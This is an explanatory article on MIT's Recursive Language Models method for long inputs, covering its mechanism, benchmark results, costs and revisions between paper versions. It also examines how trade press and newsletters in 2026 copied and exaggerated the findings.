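# How the press and commentators received MIT's Recursive Language Models in 2026

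## What are Recursive Language Models?

A Recursive Language Model (RLM) is a way of running an ordinary large language model (LLM) on a text far longer than the model can read at once. An LLM is a program, trained on text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. In an RLM, the prompt stays outside the model, in a programming session, and the model writes code to look at parts of it and to call further models on those parts. Alex L. Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out the method in *Recursive Language Models*, a paper they posted on 31 December 2025. Over the next four months, newsletters, trade press and software developers in several countries described it in conflicting ways. Some called it "infinite memory", while others called it an old trick under a new name.

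### The trouble with long texts

Language models read and write in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in during one call. GPT-5, the OpenAI model used in many of the MIT experiments, has a context window of 272,000 tokens, or slightly more than two such novels.

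Even when a text fits in the context window, a model's accuracy can fall as the input grows, a problem called context rot. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models in *Context Rot* and found that they became less reliable as the input got longer, even on simple tasks. All three work at Chroma, which sells search software for AI applications and so has an interest in short prompts, but Zhang and colleagues saw the same decline in GPT-5. The Decoder reported that, in a separate part of the Chroma study, models did worse with a full conversation history than with only the relevant sections.

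Context rot sets in at different lengths for different tasks, so no single figure describes how much text a model can handle. Zhang and colleagues point out that the best models can find one planted phrase among more than a million tokens but struggle with far shorter texts when the answer depends on almost every line.

One response is to build models with bigger context windows, which is expensive. A Stanford seminar on the method, *Recursive Language Models* (2026), lists retraining, larger models and specially prepared data among the costs. Most developers use one of two remedies that don't change the model.

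Compaction means replacing earlier text with a summary so that the rest fits in the context window. Coding assistants do this during long jobs. The model loses whatever the summary leaves out. Zhang and colleagues say compaction relies on the assumption that the model can safely forget some early details, but nobody knows when the summary is made which details a later step will need.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection for relevant passages and puts only those into the prompt. This works well when a few passages contain the answer and the search finds them, but badly when the answer is spread over the whole collection. Every passage is then relevant, so the selected ones fill the context window just as the full text would.

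### How the method works

In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues compare their idea to an old technique in data processing. A computer with a small, fast main memory can process a much larger data set if the program carefully manages what it fetches and when. In this comparison, the context window corresponds to the small memory.

The harness is the software around a model that controls the model's input and tools and coordinates its calls. It first starts a REPL (short for "read-eval-print loop"), a programming session that runs code piece by piece, returns the output and keeps its variables between steps. It then stores the whole prompt in a variable in that session, under a short name such as `context`. The prompt, which may be ten million tokens long, is now in ordinary computer memory, and no model has read any of it.

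Next the harness calls the root model, which receives the question, writes the code and gives the final answer. The root model gets the length of the text, a short extract from the beginning, and instructions for reaching the rest, but not the full text.

The root model replies with code. The first lines usually print a small sample to show what kind of text the input is, and later lines search for keywords or split the text at line breaks or headings. The harness runs the code and returns a shortened version of the printed output. The shortening is essential because a root model that could print everything would soon fill its window with the text that the harness had kept out of it. If the window holds *K* tokens and each turn adds at most *c*, the root model has room for *K*/*c* turns. With *K* = 272,000 and an illustrative *c* of 2,000, that is 136 turns, and the code can make any number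 of further calls in each one.

Each of those further calls, known as a sub-call, is a fresh model call that the root model's code makes on a piece of the text. The session contains a function, named `llm_query` in the authors' version, that sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply. Code can call this function inside a loop, so a few lines of Python can ask the same question about a thousand pieces. Whether this differs from the "subagents" that many products already had is disputed, as discussed later. A sub-call receives only the piece and the instruction that the code passed along, not the other pieces or the root model's earlier steps. The code stores the reply in a variable, and the root model receives it only if the code prints it.

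To finish, the root model either writes out an answer or names the variable that holds one. If it names a variable, the answer, too, can be longer than anything a model could write in one go. This step can also go wrong. In one run that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, using the open model Qwen3-Coder, the code had already assembled the answer in a variable. The root model then redid the work several times and, instead of naming the variable, wrote out a different answer, which was wrong.

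How many levels of this did the authors use? Mostly one. They count depth from zero:

| Maximum depth | What the root model's code can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Search and cut the text, with no sub-calls |
| 1 (the default) | Start sub-calls to an ordinary model |
| 2 or 3 | Start sub-calls that are themselves RLMs, each with its own REPL and its own sub-calls |

The earliest coverage was based on the first version of the paper, which reported results only for recursion depths 0 and 1. The May 2026 version also reported results for depths 2 and 3.

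The method doesn't require changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the page that hosts the code, presents the method as a swap of one function call for another. Instead of sending a prompt directly to a model, a developer sends it to the RLM software, which calls the same model. The model has to be good at writing code. Zhang and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3-8B struggled in this role, and they later trained a version of it on about a thousand recorded runs. That training was optional, and they used GPT-5 without modification.

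Using a model "as it was" still involved some adjustment of its instructions. The researchers wrote their standing instructions for GPT-5. When they gave the same text to Qwen3-Coder, it started thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks, so they added a warning about the cost. By default, the code that the model writes runs on the user's own machine. The researchers advise against this for production systems on their code page, where they also offer isolated environments.

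### A worked example

Suppose a company has 10,000 letters of complaint from one year, each about 100 tokens long. That makes 1,000,000 tokens, nearly four times what GPT-5 can take in. The question is: how many letters complain about late delivery, and in which month were there most? (The case and its figures are invented; the procedure is the authors'.)

The root model starts with the question, the standing instructions, the length of the text and the first few lines. Its first piece of code prints two or three letters, which show that every letter opens with a date and a customer number and that a blank line separates one letter from the next. Its second piece of code splits the text at the blank lines into a list named `letters` and prints its length, 10,000. So far the root model has read perhaps 3,000 tokens, most of them instructions.

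Keyword search would be a poor way to go on. "My parcel still hasn't come" is a complaint about late delivery and contains neither word. Something has to read each letter for its meaning, so the root model writes a loop:

```python
labels = []
for i in range(0, 10000, 500):
    piece = "\n\n".join(letters[i:i+500])
    reply = llm_query("For each letter, write LATE if it complains "
                      "of late delivery, otherwise OTHER. "
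                      "One word per line.\n\n" + piece)
    labels.extend(reply.splitlines())
```

The loop runs 20 times. Each time, it sends the next 500 letters, about 50,000 tokens, to a fresh model with the instruction on top. That is well within the context window and short enough to limit context rot. Each sub-call returns 500 words and has no information about the other sub-calls or the question of months.

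The replies accumulate in `labels`. A few more lines of code then combine them without calling a model. The code matches each label to the date at the head of its letter, counts the LATE labels by month and prints twelve numbers. The root model reads those numbers, about a hundred tokens, and returns the result that 2,140 letters contained complaints about late delivery, with the most, 311, in March.

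The twenty sub-calls, each of a manageable size, have together read all 1,000,000 tokens once, and the root model has read well under one per cent of them. The company pays for every call. The total is only as accurate as the labels. If one sub-call skips a letter and returns 499 labels instead of 500, every later label is matched to the wrong letter, unless the root model's code checks the count.

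Compaction could handle this particular question by carrying a running tally from one summary to the next. But it couldn't then find the customers who complained of late delivery twice, because the individual letters would be gone. The RLM still has both `letters` and `labels`. RAG would return the letters that best matched "late delivery", up to a limit set by the developer, and counting those would tell you little about the full 10,000.

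Some questions, such as what the company's customers were angriest about, can't be answered by adding up results. For these, the paper's standing instructions suggest giving the answers from all the pieces to one last sub-call, which writes the conclusion. That brings back some of the weakness of compaction, since the last sub-call works from twenty short reports and not from the letters. A letter in the seventeenth piece might also withdraw a complaint made in the third. No sub-call would receive both letters, so the link would go unnoticed unless the root model's code brought letters from the same customer together.

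Real runs look much like this, though often with less reading. Zhang and colleagues show one in which GPT-5 had 1,000 documents, totaling 8.3 million tokens, and a roundabout question about who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a stew. The root model's code searched for phrases from the question, such as "beauty pageant", and for names that weren't in it, including the Philippine province of La Union and the stew dinengdeng, which GPT-5 had evidently learned in training. One article looked promising. A sub-call read it and found a name, and two more sub-calls checked the details. The answer was right, and the run cost about eight cents. It was cheap because no model read most of the documents, but this was also a risk, since the run depended on a good guess about what to search for.

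In another of their examples, GPT-5 had to pick the correct statement about a software project of 900,000 tokens. This run was closer to the example with the complaint letters. The code divided the project into parts, sub-calls looked for clues in each part, and a final sub-call weighed the clues. GPT-5 chose correctly, and the run cost 27 cents.

### The name and the dates

"Language model" in the name refers to the whole system, not just the LLM inside it. The system takes in text and returns text, as an ordinary model does, and according to the project's code page, anything that does this is itself a language model. "Recursive" is a programming term for a procedure that calls itself. Here it refers to the sub-calls, though it describes the paper's standard set-up only loosely. The root model was GPT-5, while the sub-calls went to the smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and at depth 1 a sub-call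 is a plain model call with no REPL of its own. An RLM calls another RLM only at depth 2 or higher.

Other researchers use the same name for a different method. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026) describes a "recursive model" that learns to open a separate workspace for part of a problem, solve that part and carry only the answer back. The two methods are similar, but this one concerns how a model learns to reason in steps, while MIT's concerns where a long prompt is kept.

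The MIT work first appeared as a blog post in October 2025. By 15 October, programmers were discussing it on the forum Hacker News, in the thread *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* (2025). (A later Scientific American profile, *Alex L. Zhang*, wrongly dates the post to 2024.) The paper followed on 31 December 2025, with revisions on 28 January and 11 May 2026. The May date is the latest recorded in *long context needs recursion not bigger windows*, a blog post about the paper.

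The May revision, which came after the wave of coverage, changed a claim in the abstract as well as the depths tested. In the first version, Zhang and colleagues wrote that RLMs handle inputs "up to two orders of magnitude" beyond a model's context window, or up to a hundred times as long. They changed this to "more than an order of magnitude", or more than ten times.

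## What did the MIT experiments show?

The longest inputs in the MIT experiments ran to about 11 million tokens, or 40 times GPT-5's context window. In December, Zhang and colleagues claimed their method could handle inputs 100 times the window, which would be 27 million tokens, but they report no test of that length. The experiments do support the May wording, which says more than ten times. How long an input the method can handle also depends heavily on the task. The 11-million-token inputs came from a test in which a model has to find a few useful documents and can ignore the rest, and inputs were far shorter in tests where nearly every line mattered.

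### The tests and the rival methods

For the December version, the researchers used GPT-5 (with GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls) and Qwen3-Coder. They picked five tests that differ in how quickly the work grows as the text gets longer.

In the easiest test, S-NIAH (short for "single needle in a haystack"), a model has to find one phrase or number in a mass of unrelated text. BrowseComp-Plus is harder because the model has to piece the answer together from several documents. The question about the festival named after a stew comes from this test. For each of 150 questions, the researchers supplied 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens, including those needed for the answer. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about software projects of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. In all three tests, the number of relevant passages stays about the same however long the text is.

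In OOLONG, a model gets a list of quiz questions, such as "What is a tonne?", and has to work out, for example, whether more of them ask for a number or for a description. The questions aren't labeled by type, so the model has to read nearly all of them, and a list twice as long takes twice the work. The researchers used 50 OOLONG tasks of 131,000 tokens each. For OOLONG-Pairs, they wrote 20 new questions about pairs of entries in similar lists of 32,000 tokens.

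Most scores are percentages of correct answers. OOLONG gives partial credit when the answer is a count. An answer that is off by one gets 75% of the point, and each further unit of error multiplies the score by 0.75. OOLONG-Pairs uses a different measure, explained below.

The researchers compared the RLM with the same model on its own and with two common workarounds. One was a compaction agent, which used the much cheaper GPT-5-nano to write its summaries in the GPT-5 runs. The other was CodeAct, an agent that can run code but takes the whole prompt into its context window. It could also search the text by keyword where that made sense. In May they added a version of CodeAct with sub-calls and two coding assistants, OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code. They tested each assistant with the text in its prompt and again with the text in a file.

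### The main results

The scores below are out of 100. "RLM" means the standard version with a recursion depth of 1, and "best rival" means the strongest other method using the same model.

| Test | Model | Model alone | Best rival, December | Best rival, May | RLM | RLM without sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | GPT-5 | 24.0 | 58.0 (compaction) | 64.0 (OpenCode, file) | 62.0 | 58.0 |
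| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5 | 0.0 | 70.5 (compaction) | 94.0 (OpenCode, file) | 91.3 | 88.0 |
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | 44.0 | 46.0 (compaction) | 52.0 (OpenCode, file) | 56.0 | 36.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | GPT-5 | 0.04 | 24.7 (CodeAct, search) | 28.4 (CodeAct, sub-calls) | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| CodeQA | Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 50.0 (compaction) | 50.0 (compaction) | 56.0 | 66.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-Coder | 0.0 | 38.0 (compaction) | 58.0 (OpenCode, file) | 44.7 | 46.0 |
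| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 44.1 (compaction) | 44.1 (compaction) | 48.0 | 43.5 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder | 0.06 | 0.3 (compaction) | 2.1 (OpenCode, file) | 23.1 | 17.3 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the inputs didn't fit in its context window. It scored 24 on CodeQA, about what guessing would get on four-option questions, and some of those inputs were also too long. On these two tests, the gap between GPT-5 alone and the RLM mostly reflects the already known limit of GPT-5's context window, so comparing the RLM with rival methods is more informative.

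In December the RLM beat every rival on all four tests, with both models. But in the May additions, OpenCode scored higher than the RLM on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus when it used GPT-5 and had the text in a file. The margins are small (on BrowseComp-Plus, 141 right answers against 137), but in December the RLM had led that test by 21 points. With the text in its prompt instead, OpenCode scored 18 on CodeQA and zero on BrowseComp-Plus, so its higher scores came almost entirely from moving the text into a file.

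Zhang and colleagues write in the May abstract that the RLM with GPT-5 beats compaction by 26%, CodeAct with sub-calls by 130% and Claude Code by 13%. Each figure is the median relative gain over the four tests. The abstract leaves out OpenCode with the text in a file, which the RLM beats by about 2% on the same calculation. OpenCode is the fairer comparison because it ran on GPT-5, as the RLM did, while Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.1.

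The last column of the table shows how much the results depend on sub-calls. Searching and cutting the text with code was nearly enough for finding things. Without sub-calls, GPT-5 lost about three points on BrowseComp-Plus and spent less than half as much per question, while Qwen3-Coder did better on both CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus. But on OOLONG, GPT-5 without sub-calls fell to 36, below the 44 it got by reading the list directly. Code can't tell what sort of answer a quiz question calls for, and the researchers saw models without sub-calls fall back on keyword rules.

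### What "10 million tokens" means

The claim that RLMs work on more than 10 million tokens rests on BrowseComp-Plus alone. The figure is the size of the document collection, and no model has to read that much. The researchers estimate that feeding a whole collection once to GPT-5-mini, if its context window were large enough, would cost $1.50 to $2.75. The average RLM run cost $0.99, including the cost of GPT-5, so in a typical run the models can't have read the whole collection.

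Skipping irrelevant documents is sensible, and it worked: in a smaller trial with 20 of the questions, the RLM got every one right. But this result doesn't show how well the RLM would do on a task in which all 10 million tokens matter, and nobody at MIT reported such a test. In December the longest OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs inputs had 262,144 tokens, which fits in GPT-5's window. In May the researchers extended both tests to about a million tokens, nearly four times the window. The RLM's accuracy fell as the lists grew, though more slowly than that of GPT-5 alone.

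### OOLONG-Pairs and the figures 58.00 and 0.04

Much of the coverage repeated two scores, 58.00 for the RLM and 0.04 for GPT-5 alone. Both are GPT-5 results on OOLONG-Pairs, from the main results table in the December version of the paper. The inputs had 32,000 tokens, less than an eighth of GPT-5's context limit, so the comparison doesn't test whether an RLM can handle inputs beyond that limit.

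Each line of the input gives a date, a user number and a quiz question. A typical task is to list every pair of users who have each asked at least one question whose answer is a number or a place. This is difficult because the number of pairs grows much faster than the list. A list of *n* entries contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 entries make 499,500 pairs and 2,000 make 1,999,000, about four times as many.

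A language model doesn't have to judge each pair, however. In one run that the researchers reproduce, Qwen3-Coder had a list of 787 quiz questions, which makes 309,291 possible pairs. Eight sub-calls sorted the questions into categories, about a hundred at a time. Ordinary code then picked out the 131 users who met the condition and paired them in two thousandths of a second. This run, mentioned earlier, still ended in a wrong answer. With this method, the amount of reading grows only in proportion to the length of the list. The pairing work grows with the square of that length, but a computer can do it in almost no time.

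The length of the answer is a separate problem. Those 131 users make 8,515 pairs, or roughly 128,000 characters, which is longer than the input. An RLM can return such a list from a variable, but GPT-5 alone has to write out every line, and its score drops sharply if it stops early.

That measure, F1, combines precision (*P*, the share of the listed pairs that are right) and recall (*R*, the share of the right pairs that appear in the list):

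F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a model lists 100 of the 8,515 pairs and makes no mistakes. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 1.2%, so its F1 is 2.3 out of 100. A score near zero can therefore result from a short answer as well as from misreading the list, and the researchers say that both the reading and the length of the answer make the task hard. Because a partly complete list earns a partial score, the RLM's score of 58.00 does not mean that it answered 58% of the questions correctly.

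The RLM's score of 58 is 1,450 times the 0.04 it was compared with, but a ratio is close to meaningless when the denominator is almost zero. In May the researchers raised every nonzero score below 0.1 to 0.1, which alone would cut the factor to 580. The comparisons with other methods that could run code are more informative. CodeAct with sub-calls scored 28.4, and the RLM without sub-calls scored 43.9. The full RLM's 14-point lead over the version without sub-calls is still substantial, though it rests on 20 questions.

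### Where the model alone did as well or better

On short texts, GPT-5 alone was slightly better. The RLM was consistently better only beyond 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 words. In principle an RLM could always match the plain model by passing the whole prompt to a single sub-call of the same model, but in these tests the extra steps did some harm. Zhang and colleagues concluded in December that the plain model is the better choice below some length. They kept the 16,384-token threshold in the May version but dropped that conclusion from the discussion. They wrote in both abstracts that RLMs do far better "even for shorter prompts", which is true at the 32,000 and 131,000 tokens in the main table but not for a ten-page document.

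There was also little to gain on S-NIAH, where GPT-5 alone held up well as the text grew.

LongCoT-mini, a test added in May, gave more mixed results. Its prompts are short, but its problems require long chains of reasoning in which one step depends on the answers to others. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems alone and 50.6% as an RLM. The whole gain came from chemistry, logic and chess. The RLM did worse than the model alone in mathematics (5.6% against 26.0%) and computer science (11.0% against 40.4%).

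The researchers then added detailed instructions for splitting up such problems, and the RLM's score rose to 65.6%, overtaking the model alone in every subject. Similar instructions lowered the score of GPT-5.2 alone to 28.6%, so the harness clearly contributed to the gain. But these instructions were written for this kind of problem, whereas in the main experiments each method used the same instructions for every task.

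### Cost and running time

With GPT-5, the average RLM run cost $0.11 on CodeQA, against $0.13 for the model alone. It cost about twice as much as the model alone on OOLONG-Pairs ($0.33 against $0.16) and about three times as much on OOLONG ($0.43 against $0.14). Yet the median RLM run was cheaper than the median run of GPT-5 alone, because a few very expensive runs raised the RLM average. On OOLONG the standard deviation was $0.85, about twice the average, and because costs can't be negative, a spread that wide implies a long tail of expensive runs. Someone budgeting for thousands of questions would need the average, though a single question would usually cost less.

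The researchers also describe the RLM as up to three times cheaper than compaction, though that depends on the test. Compaction cost twelve times as much as the RLM on CodeQA ($1.31) but less than a third as much on OOLONG ($0.13). They give no costs for OpenCode, the strongest rival.

Wasted sub-calls explain part of the tail. On OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder made about 500 sub-calls in an average successful run. More calls didn't guarantee that the model read all the input. In one run with hundreds of sub-calls, the code shown in the paper stops after 1,000 of the 3,182 quiz questions, although the task forbids estimates. The run counted as a success because its answer was right.

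Running time also depended on the sub-calls. In the festival example, a keyword search through 8.3 million tokens took 0.16 seconds. In the run with 787 quiz questions, the eight sub-calls that sorted them took 77 seconds. The researchers' software ran sub-calls one at a time, which they say slowed their experiments and accounts for most of the time in the longest runs. They expect parallel sub-calls and a time limit to help, and they warn that running times depend on the machine and the model provider's speed.

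### Deeper recursion

Letting sub-calls start their own sub-calls helped GPT-5 most on the hardest test, OOLONG-Pairs, where its score rose from 58.0 at depth 1 to 65.5 at depth 2 and 76.0 at depth 3. It gained only two points on OOLONG, and it scored lower on CodeQA at depth 3 than at depth 1.

Qwen3-Coder gained more than 20 points on BrowseComp-Plus but fell from 48 to 26 on OOLONG at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's frequent syntax errors, which also occur in sub-calls when those have to write code.

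Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in an independent test, *Think, But Don't Overthink*, which ran two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on S-NIAH and OOLONG. Depth 1 improved accuracy on the complex reasoning tasks, but depth 2 lowered it. Using an RLM at all for simple retrieval also lowered accuracy. In one case the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Deeper recursion seems to help when the model writes reliable code and the task is hard enough, though the only evidence of a steady gain comes from GPT-5 on one test.

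### How the paper changed

Journalists who wrote before 28 January had only the December version and the October blog post to go on. Besides the claim about reach and the recursion depths, these things differ between the December and May versions:

| | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, according to the abstract | "comparable (or cheaper)" | "comparable" |
| Coding assistants among the rivals | None | OpenCode, Claude Code |
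| Longest OOLONG inputs | 262,144 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
| RLM with GPT-5 on OOLONG | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Tests of long reasoning | None | LongCoT-mini |
| Models trained for the method | None | RLM-Qwen3-8B and a version of Qwen3-4B |

The January revision, which came between the two, can't have included LongCoT-mini, because other researchers didn't publish it until April. It probably didn't include deeper recursion either, since Wang still described that in March as something the paper had left for future work.

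The trained models matter because all the results in the December version came from models that had not been trained to act as the root model. To make RLM-Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues had the much larger Qwen3-Coder attempt 750 tasks as an RLM, three times each. They discarded the runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left about a thousand. Many of the recorded runs contained mistakes, which the researchers corrected with a program before training the small model to imitate the runs. In 16% of the turns they cleaned, for instance, Qwen3-Coder had misused the marker for a final answer.

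The training took 48 hours of computing on an H100, a standard AI chip. It raised the small model's scores by a median of 28% across the four main tests, none of which the model had trained on, and made its runs more than three times as fast. According to the abstract, the trained model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, "approaches the quality of vanilla GPT-5" on three tasks. That is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing on two of the four tests and no better than guessing on a third.

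Besides the trouble described earlier with instructions and with models that program poorly, the researchers found that models which reason at length before answering can run out of room for output. One such model, Qwen3-235B, improved only from 30 to 38 on OOLONG for this reason. Models also sometimes submit a plan as their final answer. In December the researchers called current models inefficient at deciding what to read. In the May version they also warned that the cost of sub-calls can rise sharply, and conceded that harder and more natural tests of long texts remain "highly underexplored".

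## Who covered the work, and how did the story change as it spread?

Trade sites and AI newsletters did nearly all the reporting. Most described the mechanism correctly but were less careful with the results, and their mistakes usually made the method look better than the researchers had claimed. Ben Dickson of VentureBeat interviewed Zhang in January. Most other writers worked from the paper or each other's articles, and none of the main pieces quoted an outside expert.

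### The coverage in order of date

Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, posted its own account of the method on 1 January 2026, the day after the paper appeared. On 2 January, Asif Razzaq published *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, a news article about both the MIT paper and RLMEnv, Prime Intellect's version of the method for agents on long tasks. The Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan covered the story on 4 January in an article on the business news site 36Kr.

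InfoQ, a site for professional software developers, also covered the work in January, in *MIT's Recursive Language Models Improve Performance on Long-Context Tasks*. It reported that RLMs can handle prompts "up to 100x longer" than ordinary models. It quoted the paper, including an acknowledgment that the best way to build an RLM was still unclear, and a post on X in which Zhang called the method "bitter-lesson-pilled". (The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise.) But InfoQ also wrote that context rot is "even more visible" when a model has to find a random fact in a long text. Zhang and colleagues reported nearly the opposite, that the best models find such facts reliably.

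Newsletters picked up the paper in mid-January. Generative AI Newsletter announced that MIT had "solved AI's memory problem", within about three days of a nearly identical headline on the technology site eWeek. On 16 January, *R.I.P. Basic Prompting* (Dominguez, 2026) presented the method as a way to get better answers from ChatGPT.

The fullest account, *MIT's new 'recursive' framework lets LLMs process 10 million tokens* (Dickson, 2026), appeared on 20 January in VentureBeat, a technology news site with many business readers. Dickson explained the mechanism step by step, gave the main scores, and warned that a few runs become expensive when a model gets stuck in a loop or checks its work too often. Zhang told him that users would "likely have to implement your own guardrails", and that RLMs work alongside RAG and don't replace it. Dickson also reported, without a second opinion, Zhang's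 argument that bigger context windows won't solve the problem of long inputs, because training a model to use them well takes exponentially more examples as the window grows.

On 26 January Dickson published another article on his own site, TechTalks, this time with "infinite context" in the headline. The magazine Open Source For You ran a short piece, *RLMs From MIT Enable 10 Million Token Reasoning Without Retraining*, that closely follows the VentureBeat article.

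The last of the main articles, *Context As An External Variable*, ran in spring in The Batch, the weekly newsletter from Andrew Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI. It appeared in the issue titled *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. Blockchain.News' *Recursive Language Models Breakthrough* (2026) shows that the company was promoting the article on X by 2 April.

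| Date in 2026 | Outlet or author | Main claim | Costs and limits | People quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | InfoQ | Prompts up to 100 times longer | No costs; one limit, quoted from the paper | Zhang, from X |
| Mid-January | Generative AI Newsletter | AI's memory problem is solved | Calls the method economical, with no figures or limits | None |
| 16 January | Dominguez | ChatGPT can reason far better | No costs; says a chat box can't fully reproduce the system | None |
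| 20 January | VentureBeat | 10 million tokens without context rot | Both, in some detail | Zhang, interviewed |
| 26 January | TechTalks | "Infinite context" | No costs in the free part; says the model must be good at code | None in the free part |
| Probably late January | Open Source For You | 10 million tokens without retraining | Neither | None |
| By 2 April | The Batch | Long inputs with less loss of detail | Neither | None |

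All seven outlets explained that the text stays outside the model and that the model uses code to access it. They differed in how easily readers could check the rest of what they reported. InfoQ quoted the paper, VentureBeat reproduced its diagrams, and The Batch named all three authors. Open Source For You mentioned the code on GitHub but not the paper or any of its authors.

### Four articles from one interview

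The best evidence that Open Source For You worked from VentureBeat is the last sentence of its article, which describes RLMs as a complement to RAG and not a replacement, as Zhang had told Dickson. The two articles also share the phrases "drop-in replacement" and "systems problem", and they list the same uses (codebase analysis, legal review, multi-step reasoning) in the same order. TechVerda's *MIT's 'Recursive' LLMs Shatter Token Limits, Solving the Context Rot Problem* (2026), dated 27 January, repeats "systems problem" and "out-of-core". With Dickson's second article, that makes four pieces in about a week that probably go back to one reporter. A reader who saw all four could easily have taken them for independent confirmation.

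The story also lost its warnings as outlets copied it. Open Source For You repeated the 91.33% score on BrowseComp-Plus but left out the expensive runs, the runaway sub-calls and the need for guardrails. It added its own claim that RLMs move long-context AI away from proprietary systems and toward open ones. The score doesn't support this, because it came from GPT-5, a proprietary model. The open model Qwen3-Coder scored 44.66% on the same test.

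Dickson's account has errors too. He wrote that on BrowseComp-Plus the RLM was up to three times cheaper than compaction. The researchers did use the phrase "up to 3×", but in a discussion of costs that left BrowseComp-Plus out. On that test, the average RLM run with GPT-5 cost $0.99 and the average compaction run cost $0.57, so the RLM was about 74% more expensive. (With Qwen3-Coder the RLM was more than ten times cheaper, at $0.84 against $8.98. Neither comparison gives a factor of three.)

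A second error spread further. Dickson wrote that as tasks get harder, GPT-5's performance falls while the RLM's "holds steady", and the VentureBeat headline promised 10 million tokens "without context rot". The researchers had written in one caption that the RLM "maintains strong performance", which is easy to read that way, but in discussing the same graph they say that its performance also declines, at a much slower rate. The slower decline is a useful result, but Open Source For You repeated "without context rot" and TechVerda reported that the problem was solved.

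The Batch worked from the paper itself, in a later version than the January writers had. It gave results for RLM-Qwen3-8B, the small model trained for the method, and reported that the RLM with GPT-5 still scored about 50% on OOLONG-Pairs at a million tokens. Neither result was in the December version, and The Batch went out before the May revision, so both must have been added on 28 January. The Batch also explained that GPT-5 scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the input exceeded the model's limit, which was more careful than Dickson's statement in VentureBeat that ordinary models "failed completely".

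The Batch mistakenly compared scores from different underlying models. It set the RLM's 58% on OOLONG-Pairs, achieved with GPT-5, against "about 0.3 percent" for agents that use retrieval or summaries, which were running on Qwen3-Coder. With GPT-5, the agent that could run code and search by keyword scored 24.67. The RLM's score was a little more than double that, but The Batch's comparison made the gap look nearly two hundredfold.

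DeepLearning.AI then posted on X about its article in The Batch, and Blockchain.News wrote up the post. The article had said that models given long texts lose track of details or "devolve into nonsense". Blockchain.News wrote that RLMs reduce "hallucinations", false statements that a model makes up. The MIT tests counted right and wrong answers and didn't measure hallucinations.

### Two comparisons that kept coming back

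Some writers explained the method using the paper's own comparison with "out-of-core" algorithms, in which a computer fetches data as needed. Dickson illustrated this in both of his articles with a hard drive that holds the data while the computer loads small chunks. His TechTalks version was simpler, using "RAM" (a computer's working memory) in place of the technical term.

The hard drive comparison is a good description of where the text is kept, but it isn't literal. The text of an RLM's prompt normally sits in the computer's working memory, and the context window is the small, fast store in the comparison. The comparison also leaves out the sub-calls. In the example of the complaint letters, the root model never fetched most of the letters, because twenty other model calls read them and sent back labels.

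The second comparison was with a person reading a long document. eWeek's *MIT Just Solved AI’s Memory Problem (And It’s Brilliantly Simple)* described someone who gets a question about page 47 of a 300-page PDF and turns straight to the right section. A blog post, gu-log's *MIT Research*, used the example of a 500-page contract and its table of contents. The Batch described a reader who works through a long document one section at a time.

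The comparison to turning to page 47 roughly fits GPT-5's search for the beauty pageant winner, where nearly all of the 1,000 documents were irrelevant. It fits OOLONG poorly, because every entry counts and a reader who skips most of the pages gets the wrong total. The Batch's comparison to one person reading section by section covers both cases better, but that person remembers the earlier sections, while a sub-call has no access to them.

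### StartupHub and the hundredfold gain

In one sentence, the December abstract says that RLMs handle inputs "up to two orders of magnitude beyond model context windows" and "dramatically outperform" ordinary models in quality. The figure refers to input length, but the news site StartupHub applied it to quality and reported "performance gains" of two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold.

A gain of that size is impossible on most of the tests. GPT-5 alone scored 44 out of 100 on OOLONG, so a perfect system would score only 2.3 times as high. On CodeQA, where GPT-5 scored 24, a perfect system would score 4.2 times as high. The RLM's December scores on the two tests were 56.5 and 62, or 1.3 and 2.6 times those of GPT-5 alone. Zhang and colleagues summed up the improvement over ordinary models and rival methods as "up to 2×". Only OOLONG-Pairs gives a ratio above 100, because GPT-5's score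 there was almost zero.

The sentence StartupHub relied on was itself too strong, since the longest inputs in the tests were about 40 times GPT-5's context window, not 100. In TechTalks, Dickson repeated the claim of two orders of magnitude, but then gave an example of 10 million tokens on a model limited to 272,000, which is only about 37 times the limit.

### The results credited to GPT-5.2

Generative AI Newsletter, citing the MIT paper, reported that "RLM-augmented GPT-5.2" keeps a stable accuracy up to a million tokens and beats RAG on complex tasks. In the version of the paper available in January, the researchers had tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder as the root of an RLM, but not GPT-5.2. They added GPT-5.2 in May, but only for LongCoT-mini, whose prompts are short, so the newsletter's claim doesn't describe that experiment either.

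The million-token figure has no clear source in the December paper. The experiments that measured how accuracy changes with length used inputs of up to 262,144 tokens. CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus had longer inputs, but the researchers gave only one overall score for each, so the results don't show whether accuracy stayed stable as length increased. The later result in The Batch, about 50% on OOLONG-Pairs at a million tokens, is below the 58% that the RLM scored at 32,000.

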